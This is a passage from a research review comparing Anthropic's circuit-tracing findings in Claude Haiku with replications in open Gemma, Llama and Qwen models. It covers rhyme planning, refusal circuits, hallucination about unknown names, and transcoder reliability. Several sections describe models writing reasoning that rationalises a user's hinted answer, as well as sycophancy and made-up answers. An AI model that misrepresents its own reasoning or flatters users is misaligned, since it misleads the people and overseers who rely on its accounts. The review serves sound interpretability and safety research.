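| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 0% |
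| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Copying every layer at the last word is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so the middle column mainly shows how well each model rhymes and serves as a baseline for the last column. Qwen3 0.6B hardly ever rhymed with the new word, so its result at the line break is weak evidence about planning. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.2 3B rhymed very well, but copying at the line break had little or no effect on their rhymes.

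Gemma 3 27B is the only clear exception. It followed the line break in 67% of cases, even though the original rhyme word was still in the poem. The 7% in three Qwen3 models may be accidental matches. Ma and Rui ran controls with zeros and with vectors from an unrelated sentence, but only at the last word.

Copying one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B showed that only the last word had a strong effect in early layers. Around layer 30 of 62, the last word's effect dropped sharply and the line break's effect rose, reaching 63% at layer 33. A test using only later layers would therefore find the line break's effect and miss the last word's, which may partly explain why the Haiku experiment found a single effective position.

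Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When only these heads received information from the other poem's last word, 57% of lines took its rhyme, about 90% of the best single-layer result of 63%. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. These percentages are imprecise because there were only five pairs of prompts (the 95% interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%), but a separate check with steering vectors gave consistent results. Steering at the line break succeeded in 85% to 95% of cases in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma 3 27B and had no clear effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B.

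In Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, a probe can read information about the rhyme at the line break, but both models take the rhyme from the last word before it. A probe alone is therefore not enough to show which information a model uses.

### Whether small models plan

Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal and begins at 1B parameters, whereas Ma and Rui find a planning site in only one large model. They disagree mostly because they count different things as planning. Maar and colleagues accept a representation of the rhyme anywhere at the end of the first line, including on the rhyme word itself. Ma and Rui require a representation at the line break that determines the rhyme.

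Their measurements agree much better. Both found that changing the last word redirects the rhyme in small models, and that changing the line break redirects it in Gemma 3 27B but not in Llama or Qwen3. Ma and Rui tested no Gemma 2 models, so they have no result for Gemma 2 9B. Jacopin's null result at the line break of Gemma 2 2B is consistent with both studies.

The only remaining support for the claim about small models is the evidence that they prepare for the rhyme during the second line. Ma and Rui did not measure this preparation, so their study neither supports nor contradicts that evidence. A model could prepare by attending to the earlier rhyme word as it generates the line, without storing a plan at the line break.

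Size alone does not explain which models use the line break, since Gemma 2 9B does and Llama 3.1 70B does not. Tokenization may also be a factor, since Gemma splits a comma and the line break after it into two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine them into one. But a separate token is not sufficient, because the smaller Gemma 3 models tokenize text the same way as the 27B model and do not use the line break.

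Jacopin had earlier tried mean-difference vectors in Gemma 2 2B, and they never produced the target rhyme in 2,520 attempts. That result also needs a narrower reading, because those vectors acted just before the rhyme word, whereas Maar and colleagues steered at the end of the previous line. In a July 2026 revision, Jacopin cited Maar and colleagues' results and claimed only that CLTs were necessary among the six methods the study had compared.

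### A re-run and the problem of vector length

Jacopin's stress test from September 2026 includes a re-run of the steering method on three small models, with mixed results. In Llama 3.2 3B, six lines stopped rhyming and the rhyme rate fell from 60% to 30%, which implies a sample of only 20 lines. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate rose by 20 percentage points at a multiplier of 1.

Jacopin says this follows the exact protocol of Maar and colleagues and that the fall in Llama reproduces their main result, but both claims are doubtful. Jacopin steered at a fixed layer, four fifths of the way through each model, while Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer and found that the last word usually responds to steering in earlier layers. Their main result was that lines take on the new rhyme, whereas a fall in the rhyme rate could simply mean that steering disrupted the poem.

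The re-run's more useful finding is that the steering vectors differ greatly in length between models. Before multiplication, their lengths were 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore adds a vector of length 6 in Llama 3.2 1B and 174 in Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin argues that this makes comparisons between models at the same multiplier unreliable.

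Other researchers avoid the problem by setting the strength relative to the vector they are changing:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{s}{\lVert s \rVert}$$

With $c = 0.1$, for example, the added vector is always a tenth as long as the original. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) both use this form because the typical length of $h$ varies between models and layers, so a vector of fixed length can be negligible in some and overwhelming in others.

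The original comparison may still be fair even though the steering vectors differ in length. A mean-difference vector has a natural scale, because a multiplier of 1 moves the model's activations by exactly the average distance between the two groups of lines. If all of Gemma's activation vectors are longer, its steering vectors should be longer too. Jacopin gives the lengths of the steering vectors but not of the activations they change, so the re-run cannot show how unequal the steering was in relative terms. The re-run also found opposite effects in Llama and Gemma when the added vectors were equally long, but equal length could still mean much weaker steering in Gemma.

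The uncertainty mainly affects comparisons between models in Maar and colleagues' steering results. Their finding that unsteered lines lead up to the rhyme more often than chance doesn't depend on a choice of strength, because it involves no steering vector. Neither do Ma and Rui's patching results, because the patches copy whole vectors from the same model.

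## Hallucination, refusal and unfaithful reasoning

The Haiku study also traced behaviours that matter more for safety than rhyming does: how the model declines questions about people it doesn't know, refuses harmful requests, reasons towards a diagnosis, and writes out reasoning that misrepresents how it reached its answer. The table shows how much of each mechanism researchers have found in open models.

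| Mechanism in Haiku | Status in open models | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Default "can't answer" response, suppressed for known names | Partly replicated | Features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 |
| General harmful-request features, driven by features for specific harms | Partly replicated | Features for harmful concepts that trigger refusal features |
| Diagnosis through an unstated condition | Apparently untested | Two-step recall, which has a similar structure |
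| Working backward from a hinted answer | Behaviour found, mechanism untested | Models from all three families that rationalise hinted answers |

In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically studied refusal or unfaithful reasoning with circuits. This is no longer true of refusal, because researchers have since mapped refusal circuits made up of whole attention and MLP components. Two 2026 studies also used transcoder graphs, one to study refusal and the other to study unfaithful reasoning, but neither repeated Anthropic's experiments.

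### Unknown names

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku had no information about that name. When they gave it the question as plain text to complete, it wrote "Pickleball". In a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

In the graph for the apology, features for sports promote the name of a sport, while "can't answer" features promote the apology. Features that respond to chat prompts in general activate the "can't answer" features, so declining appears to be Haiku's default in a chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress it, and Haiku outputs "Basketball".

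When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. However, the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

The same features may explain one real hallucination. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one he did not write. Some known-name features were weakly active, apparently because Haiku had learned his name but not his papers. Strongly suppressing these features made Haiku decline to answer.

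Part of this result came from an open model first. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2, and showed that these features influence whether the model treats a question as answerable. Anthropic's work on Haiku confirmed their finding and added the connections between features. An open-model replication would still have to show those connections, including those through which known names suppress the model's default refusal to answer.

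Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied a related decision in ten chat-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, six of them from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used questions that have no definite answer or whose supporting text lacks the necessary information. For each question, they compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer, $z_{answer}$, with the highest among tokens that begin an admission of ignorance, $z_{abstain}$:

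$$\Delta = z_{answer} - z_{abstain} = \kappa + \sum_k v_k$$

Each $v_k$ is the direct contribution of one attention head or MLP layer, and $\kappa$ collects the remaining terms. A positive $\Delta$ means the model favors answering. $\Delta$ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% in Qwen3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components responsible by giving each component of the model an adjustable gate and training the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then added pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate. The components whose gates resisted this pressure formed the circuit, typically about 5% of the model. Those that promote answering tend to lie in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the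 answering components tenfold almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, but the models still answered many unanswerable questions even when the abstaining components were amplified a thousandfold.

This looks like the reverse of Haiku, where declining is the default and knowledge overrides it. But $v_k$ measures only direct effects on the output, so it would miss one feature suppressing another in an earlier layer. A "can't answer" feature could be active by default and still affect the output only near the end. The questions also differ, since a question about an unknowable future doesn't have to contain an unfamiliar name. Tracing the Batkin and Jordan prompts in a chat-trained Gemma 3 or Qwen3 model would be a more direct test.

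### Harmful requests

In Anthropic's main refusal example, the user asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will advertise either product alone but refuses the combination, which produces a toxic gas. To look for a general pattern, the researchers followed the connections between features across prompts and traced 200 varied harmful requests. Features for particular dangers feed into features for harmful requests in general, which lead to a refusal.

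The features for particular dangers respond mostly to ordinary text, while the general ones respond mostly to chat requests. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, and that chat training later connects this knowledge to a shared refusal mechanism.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the closest match to this structure. It describes how features for harmful concepts trigger other features that directly produce a refusal. The study deliberately kept its set of features small, so it may have missed some.

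*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models respond when people disclose suicidal thoughts, also supports the idea of a general refusal signal. The researchers derived a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests that had nothing to do with suicide or self-harm. Their results suggest that models may refuse to engage with these disclosures through the same direction. They examined six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 9B, but intervened only on Llama and Phi-4-mini. They also built transcoder graphs as a complementary analysis.

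Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, looked for the components behind a similar direction in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. A circuit of 699 connections, out of about 261,000 candidates, was enough to reproduce the refusal signal almost completely. But the circuit's parts are whole attention and MLP outputs, so it cannot show whether features for specific harms feed into a general harm feature.

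In the same study, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also examined sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A compact circuit carried the effect of steering along a sycophancy direction, but that direction explained less than a third of the difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions. This is a reason to be cautious about steering experiments, since a direction can control a behaviour without being the main way the model normally produces it.

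*SafeEvo* (2026) partly tests Anthropic's suggestion about chat training. It reports that models with only pretraining refuse 15% to 48% of harmful questions, and that a circuit with less than 1% of a model's parameters can produce these refusals by itself. Some of the wiring therefore seems to exist before chat training, which may strengthen it rather than create it. The isolated circuits refused every harmful question in the test, but if they also refuse harmless questions, this isn't evidence that they recognise harm.

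### Diagnosis

In the diagnosis example, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. When asked which one other symptom to check for, Haiku suggested visual disturbances. These are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that isn't named in the prompt.

In the graph, features for pregnancy and high blood pressure activate features for preeclampsia, which activate features for its other symptoms. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders are also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's question changed to one about reduced appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

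Lindsey and colleagues present this as one brief case study. In another case, Haiku asked a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. The graph did not show whether the model was comparing one heart condition with another or relying on simpler associations.

The August 2025 joint post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues does not include medical diagnosis among its small-model examples, and the later studies of hallucination and refusal do not cover it either. Neuronpedia users may have tried it informally.

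Two-step recall in Gemma resembles diagnosis, with Texas as the intermediate step instead of preeclampsia. But "Dallas" is enough to identify Texas, whereas a diagnosis combines several clues and has to compete with alternatives. The swap from Texas to California is therefore only indirect evidence that Gemma could do the same with symptoms. A lack of tools does not seem to be the obstacle, because researchers only need to trace the first word of the answer, and even the larger Gemma 3 models have transcoders.

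### Working backward from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku cannot calculate this cosine directly. When the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4, Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. The graph shows that it got this number by dividing the user's answer by 5.

Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written calculation changed to reach the new one. On a problem Haiku could solve, finding the square root of 0.64, it kept the correct answer whatever the user suggested. The graphs do not explain why Haiku used the hint, because that depends on attention.

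Hanna and Ameisen did not study this behaviour in Qwen3 because models of 14 billion parameters and below struggle with such tasks. Later work shows that models of this size can still produce parts of the behaviour. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found that Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B all rationalise hinted answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion, and counted a response as motivated if the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Gemma, the smallest of the three, gave motivated responses most often.

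They then trained probes to recognise these cases, using only responses that never mentioned the hint. A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that was given the full reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning was complete did better than GPT-5 nano. The models therefore contain early signs that a hint will change their answer, but a probe cannot show how the hint changes it. Choosing option B and then arguing for it is also simpler than working out which intermediate number will lead to 4.

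*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that, even without a hint, nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters often settled on an answer internally before their written reasoning reached it. The models were not necessarily working backward from that answer, since a model may recall the answer to an easy question.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) came closer to Anthropic's method in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. They used transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to trace selected words in each sentence of the model's reasoning. They then trained a detector to compare the resulting graphs with the model's representations of the sentences. Its output matched human labels of unfaithful reasoning in 69% to 78% of cases across four datasets.

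Lindsey and colleagues asked whether unfaithful reasoning leaves a general signature that would allow automatic detection. Shen and colleagues' detector is evidence that it does, but they did not intervene on individual steps, so their results do not show whether Llama works backward from a hint as Haiku does.

### Missing mechanisms and missing behaviours

A mechanism is absent if a model produces the behaviour in some other way, for example by rationalising hints without ever deriving an intermediate number from them. If the model doesn't produce the behaviour at all, as with the small models that could not rhyme, there is nothing to trace. Similarly, a model that cannot divide 4 by 5 will not work backward to 0.8, however strongly the hint influences it.

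Chat training matters as well as size when choosing a model for this replication. The version of Gemma 2 2B in Hanna and colleagues' examples has no chat training. When Haiku was completing plain text, it also made up an answer about which sport Michael Batkin plays, so a made-up answer from this version of Gemma would not show that the model lacks a "can't answer" circuit.

A mechanism can also be present but too weak to determine the output, like the late abstaining components that Nguyen and colleagues found and the planning features in the mid-sized Qwen3 models. Boosting the relevant features on failed prompts is therefore a better test for a mechanism than checking whether the model succeeds.

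### Answers spread over many tokens

Tracing back from a single token suits Haiku's refusals, because they usually begin with "I" and the researchers could trace that word as a stand-in for the decision. They could also trace the backward reasoning from one digit, the 8 in 0.8. Most written reasoning has no such decisive token. The probability of a chain of reasoning $r$ with $T$ tokens is a product:

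$$P(r \mid prompt) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(r_t \mid prompt,\, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

A hint can affect the probability of every token in the written reasoning. If it makes each of 200 tokens only 2% more likely, the complete chain becomes about 50 times as likely, although no single token's graph would show a large effect. A graph of the final answer also treats the written reasoning as given. If the hint shaped the reasoning and the reasoning led to the answer, most of the influence in that graph may come from the reasoning.

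*Thought Branches* (2025) lists several ways a hint could influence a model, including by changing how it frames the question at the start, changing how it weighs the evidence near the end, or slightly biasing its reasoning throughout. To tell these apart, the study has the model rewrite its reasoning from different points and compares the answers.

Refusals raise the same difficulty in models that reason at length before they respond. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models and found that the written reasoning influences whether the model refuses. In some of them, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. In those cases, the decision is made before the final response begins, so examining the first word of that response can't explain it.

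Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing back from an action instead of a word. Researchers would replace the token's logit with a direction that represents refusing, and trace which features contribute to it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did something similar with whole components. With transcoder features, the method could show whether features for particular kinds of harm contribute to a general refusal signal, provided the model normally uses the chosen direction.

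## Whether differences come from model size or from the tools

When a finding from Haiku fails to reappear in a small open model, the model may lack the mechanism, or the tools may not be able to show it. The chance of finding a mechanism is a product:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{present}) \times P(\text{visible} \mid \text{present})$$

How often researchers find planning in a model's poems depends on how often the model plans and on what share of those plans their tools reveal. That share depends on the transcoder, the rule for choosing features and the strength of the intervention. Anthropic's researchers found features for planned words in about half of Haiku's poems. If Haiku plans in every poem, its cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reveals about half of the plans. With a CLT that reveals a tenth as many, researchers would find plans in only about 5% of poems, even in a model that plans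 just as often.

Model size and tools each explain at least one of the differences. In Gemma 3 4B, Qian and Scherrer could switch the output language with whole vectors but not with a few hand-checked features, so the failure came from the features. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin copied the model's entire state at the line break and the rhyme still did not change, so a better transcoder would not have helped.

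### How coarse the open transcoders are

The open CLTs in the stress test have between about 430,000 and 2.5 million features across all layers, which is 12 to 70 times fewer than the 30 million in Haiku's largest CLT. Jacopin describes them as ten to two thousand times narrower, but the upper figure seems to come from comparing Haiku's total with a single layer of a Qwen3 CLT.

Even this overstates the gap, because there is less to describe in a smaller model. It is fairer to compare how much of the MLPs' output each transcoder fails to reproduce. Haiku's CLT missed 21.7%. Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B leave roughly 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained, with a replacement score of about 0.8. The two groups used different text, so the comparison is rough, but Draye's Llama CLT doesn't look much worse than Haiku's. Jacopin's Llama experiments used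 an older CLT with half as many features.

For the larger Qwen3 models, the type of transcoder may matter more than its width, because only PLTs are available. On a single example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, the PLT graph scored 0.37 and the CLT graph scored 0.61. Nearly two thirds of the influence on the output in the PLT graph therefore came from error nodes, which could hide a feature for a planned word. In their joint post, Lindsey and colleagues compared the two types on 260 prompts in GPT-2, using roughly equal numbers of parameters. CLTs generally did better, but the PLTs were not dramatically worse. CLTs also did better in Llama 3.2 1B.

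The same experiments show that no single number is enough to judge a transcoder's quality. In GPT-2, adding a skip term to PLTs lowered the reconstruction error without raising the replacement score. Fine-tuning one set of transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's reduced the difference (measured as KL divergence) from 0.33 to 0.20. But the graphs then explained slightly less, with the replacement score falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

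### How much depends on one feature

Steering results vary far more than these quality scores. In Jacopin's stress test, injecting a rhyme word multiplied its probability by between 3.8 and almost ten million. Jacopin concludes that the size of the effect depends on the transcoder, not the model. Most of the comparisons cannot establish this because the models and the transcoders changed together. The Gemma and Llama CLTs came from one developer and the Qwen3 CLTs from another.

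One pair of results avoids this problem. Jacopin tried two CLTs on Qwen3 0.6B, with the same target word and the same rule for choosing the injected feature. The word's probability rose 33,860-fold with the CLT that had 16,000 features per layer and 5.4-fold with the one that had 20,000. Changing the CLT therefore changed the increase by a factor of about 6,000 within a single model.

Even that difference depends on which feature is injected. With the 16,000-feature CLT, Jacopin first injected the feature that best matched the whole rhyme group, and the probability rose only 3.5-fold. Injecting the feature closest to the target word instead produced the 33,860-fold increase. But for another rhyme, the group feature worked about three times better than the word feature.

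The formula used to rank features can have the same effect. In Llama, a CLT seemed unable to steer the rhyme, while a PLT raised the target's probability by 0.986. Jacopin then corrected how the program ranked the CLT's features, and the CLT raised the probability by about 0.9. Without that correction, the study would have reported a large difference between the two types of transcoder when the actual difference was small.

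A failed steering experiment with one hand-picked feature is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a mechanism. The successes are also smaller than the multipliers suggest, since the word's probability was still below 1% after the 33,860-fold increase.

### Transcoder features that are really neurons

In the same October 2026 paper as their work on addition features, Shabalin and Piotrowski raise a more basic doubt about what transcoders find. They examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and found that many features are close copies of individual neurons.

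Like the Llama neurons that add numbers, each neuron in these models multiplies two weighted sums, here with weights $w_u$ and $w_g$, and writes in a direction $w_{out}$. When the neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to one of two directions, $w_u + w_g$ or $w_u - w_g$, depending on the sign of its activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature with encoder $e$ and decoder $d$ a neuron feature if both match the same neuron:

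$$|\cos(e,\; w_u \pm w_g)| > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |\cos(d,\; w_{out})| > \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ is usually 0.6 or 0.7. Neuron features make up a small part of most transcoders, but they account for over half of all feature activations in late layers.

The other features are less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and most of the features that appeared in both were neuron features. They also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in the input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone, but about 0.05 for the other features combined.

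Results from two transcoders trained on the same layer weaken the argument from width. The one with 32,000 features had 9,800 that reappeared in a second training run, and the one with a million had only 22,000. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 if positive and negative activations count separately. Making the transcoder about 30 times wider therefore raised the number of stable features only slightly above the second count. If CLTs behave the same way, the 30 million features in Haiku's CLT may not have been what made its plans visible.

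The study's evidence on CLTs is preliminary and comes from just two, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that these cross-layer connections may not correspond to anything the original model does. If so, some steps in Haiku's graphs could be artefacts, and an open-model study would be right not to find them. The main Haiku findings are fairly safe from this objection, because Anthropic's researchers confirmed them by changing the outputs of Haiku itself.

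Transcoders still capture things that individual neurons don't. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, but almost no neurons were. Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red" using three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, while the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner features for the colour.

The results also show that the effects of tools and model size can be hard to separate. In Gemma models from 1B to 27B, the share of neuron features in late-layer transcoders rose from 5.9% to 37.1%. The transcoders all had the same width, but the larger models had more neurons in each layer. Comparing a small and a large Gemma through these transcoders therefore also means comparing different mixtures of features.

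One Haiku finding also holds with a different model and a different tool. Anthropic found features in Haiku that track position within a line of text and help predict where the line will break. Gemma 3 4B has similar features. Of the eight clearest ones that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, seven closely follow the activity of a single neuron.

### Two descriptions of GPT-2

Studying one model with two methods is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of the tools. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied this task in 2023 and found a simple mechanism in which certain MLP neurons lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later years.

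Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, or 16 for every MLP neuron in the model. The researchers traced the 1711 prompt and took the features with the strongest effects on the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and calculated how much each feature $f$ contributed to the logit of each possible answer $t$:

$$\text{contribution}(f, t) = u_t \cdot \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} a_f\, w_{dec,\,f}^{\ell \to \ell'}$$

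Here $a_f$ is the feature's activation, $u_t$ is the direction the model uses to compute the logit of $t$, and the sum covers every layer the feature writes to.

Many of the features were relevant, but they did not look much like the neurons. One raised the logits of late years almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Another contributed only when the war began between 1706 and 1714, and a third only when it began in 1711. One feature promoted early years, which are usually wrong. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was most active before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons".

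Both studies used the same model, so size cannot explain the difference. In the joint post, Lindsey and colleagues attribute the narrow features to transcoder training, because using few features at a time favours specialised ones. Researchers suspect the same cause for the lookup tables in Haiku's addition. But the two studies also chose their units differently. Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts, while Goodfire selected features from a single prompt, which favours features specific to 1711. Goodfire suggests that averaging over more prompts might recover a cleaner circuit.

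### Why planning might appear only in larger models

The best evidence that size matters comes from behaviour, which doesn't depend on transcoders. The smallest Qwen3 models wrote "there are 1 dog" although they could do the subtraction, but the 14B model did not. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn. A model has to predict a later word and also work out which earlier words would suit it. The second part differs from task to task, and Qwen3 uses separate mechanisms to choose "an" before "accountant" and to prepare a rhyme. A small model may therefore use its limited capacity to learn simpler and more common patterns first.

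The training objective makes this plausible. In pretraining, a model learns to minimise

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where every $x$ is a token from the real text. If the model fails to predict "an", training still supplies the correct "an" before asking for the next word. This practice, known as teacher forcing, means that one bad choice doesn't make the later ones harder. Hanna and Ameisen take the idea that it reduces the pressure to plan from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024).

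By a rough calculation, knowing the noun lowers a model's loss about four times as much as using it one token early to choose the article. Suppose that learning who handles financial records raises the probability of "accountant" from 10% to 90%. This lowers the loss at that word by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. In Hanna and Ameisen's article task, 23% of the examples need "an". A model that ignores the noun but knows this proportion has an average loss of 0.54 at the article, so planning can lower the loss there by at most that much.

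Training rewards planning even less for rhyme. When the model predicts the last word of a line, its context contains the poet's own words, which already lead up to the rhyme, so training never penalises it for starting a line that it can't finish with a rhyme. Anticipating the rhyme would still slightly improve its predictions of the earlier words, so there is weak pressure to plan.

Teacher forcing applies to models of every size, so it may explain why planning emerges late but not why it appears first in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that capacity explains this, but they do not test it. They also expect more planning in models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs, because a bad early choice can hurt the rest of the output during that training. If so, two models of the same size could differ in how much they plan.

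### Circuits in models of different sizes

Earlier work on simpler tasks found that mechanisms change little with model size. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same text.

In one task, the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Models with 160 million or more parameters used much the same procedure. Some attention heads detected the repeated name, others steered attention away from it, and others copied the remaining name. The circuits differed slightly; for example, the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked one type of head. Larger models tended to use more components, with correlations between model size and circuit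 size of 0.6 to 0.9 across four tasks.

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, so the tasks were very unlikely to reveal an effect like the one in planning. Nearly all the models ended training with similar scores. The researchers warn that harder tasks, which allow more varied solutions, may show different trends.

Later work also complicates any comparison of circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks in five Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. It tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that removing a task's circuit harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does. The table shows the results from one of the paper's two attribution methods.

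| Units in the circuit | Share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half of examples (median) | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent partly because they contain the same general-purpose parts regardless of the task. Finding similar components in a small and a large model is therefore weak evidence that the models share a mechanism. This objection applies less to Tigges and colleagues' results on the names task, because they also tested the individual steps by intervention.

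Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B using features from sparse autoencoders, and the features behaved much like neurons. Feature circuits for the same task may therefore share few features from one prompt to another, even within one model, so it is unsurprising if a single prompt in Gemma doesn't reveal Haiku's features. The choice of attribution method also affects which circuit is found. Two methods produced component circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, while one of those methods gave an overlap of 0.56 between different tasks.

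Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one group of words also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating an extraction under the same conditions also produced a different circuit. The study did not look at individual features, but its findings are a reason to compare models by their responses to interventions rather than by the shape of their graphs.

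### What else changes along with size

Haiku differs from the open models in many ways besides size, and most comparisons between open models leave something uncontrolled as well.

| Study | What it holds fixed | What still varies besides size |
|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Family, training text, tasks | Little, but the tasks are easy |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Family, prompts, transcoder features per layer | Transcoder width relative to the model |
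| Jacopin, Qwen3 pair | Family, prompts, CLT developer, features per layer | Injected feature, CLT quality |
| Ma and Rui | Prompts, method without transcoders | Family, tokenization |
| Maar and colleagues | Prompts, method without transcoders | Family, relative steering strength |

Harrasse and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the size of their models fixed while they changed the mix of languages in the training text.

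**Model family.** Gemma 3 27B uses the line break to plan its rhyme and Llama 3.1 70B does not, so family or training can outweigh size. The type of attention may be one architectural cause of differences between families. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared six models and found that circuits were more concentrated in those with grouped-query attention, where several heads share part of their computation, than in those with multi-head attention. Attention type predicted the shape of circuits better than parameter count did. It cannot explain the difference between Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, because both use grouped-query attention, but it may affect comparisons with GPT-2 or Pythia, which do not.

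**Chat training.** Haiku is a chat model, while the four models in the stress test are base models. The effect of chat training varies by task. Chat-trained models rhymed more reliably in Maar and colleagues' study, but most of the Qwen3 base models were better at choosing "an" than their chat-trained versions.

Hanna and Ameisen used new first lines to rule out memorised couplets. Reusing Anthropic's own prompts is increasingly risky because the carrot couplet and the Dallas question have been online since March 2025, and newer models may have trained on discussions of them.

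Jacopin describes Haiku as two to three orders of magnitude larger than the models in the stress test. But Haiku's size has not been published, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how close the open models are to it or whether the largest of them are already bigger.

Hanna and Ameisen's study didn't control for the width of the transcoders relative to the models, but this probably biased the results against their conclusion. The transcoders have 163,840 features per layer, which is 160 for every entry in the 0.6B model's vector but only 32 for every entry in the 14B model's. If relative width were decisive, planning features should have been easiest to find in the smallest model, but they were most common in the largest.

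### The reversed order of Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B

One result seems to contradict the trend with size. In the stress test, steering had a stronger effect in Qwen3 0.6B than in Qwen3 1.7B, even though Jacopin used the same prompts for both models, and CLTs from the same developer with the same number of features per layer.

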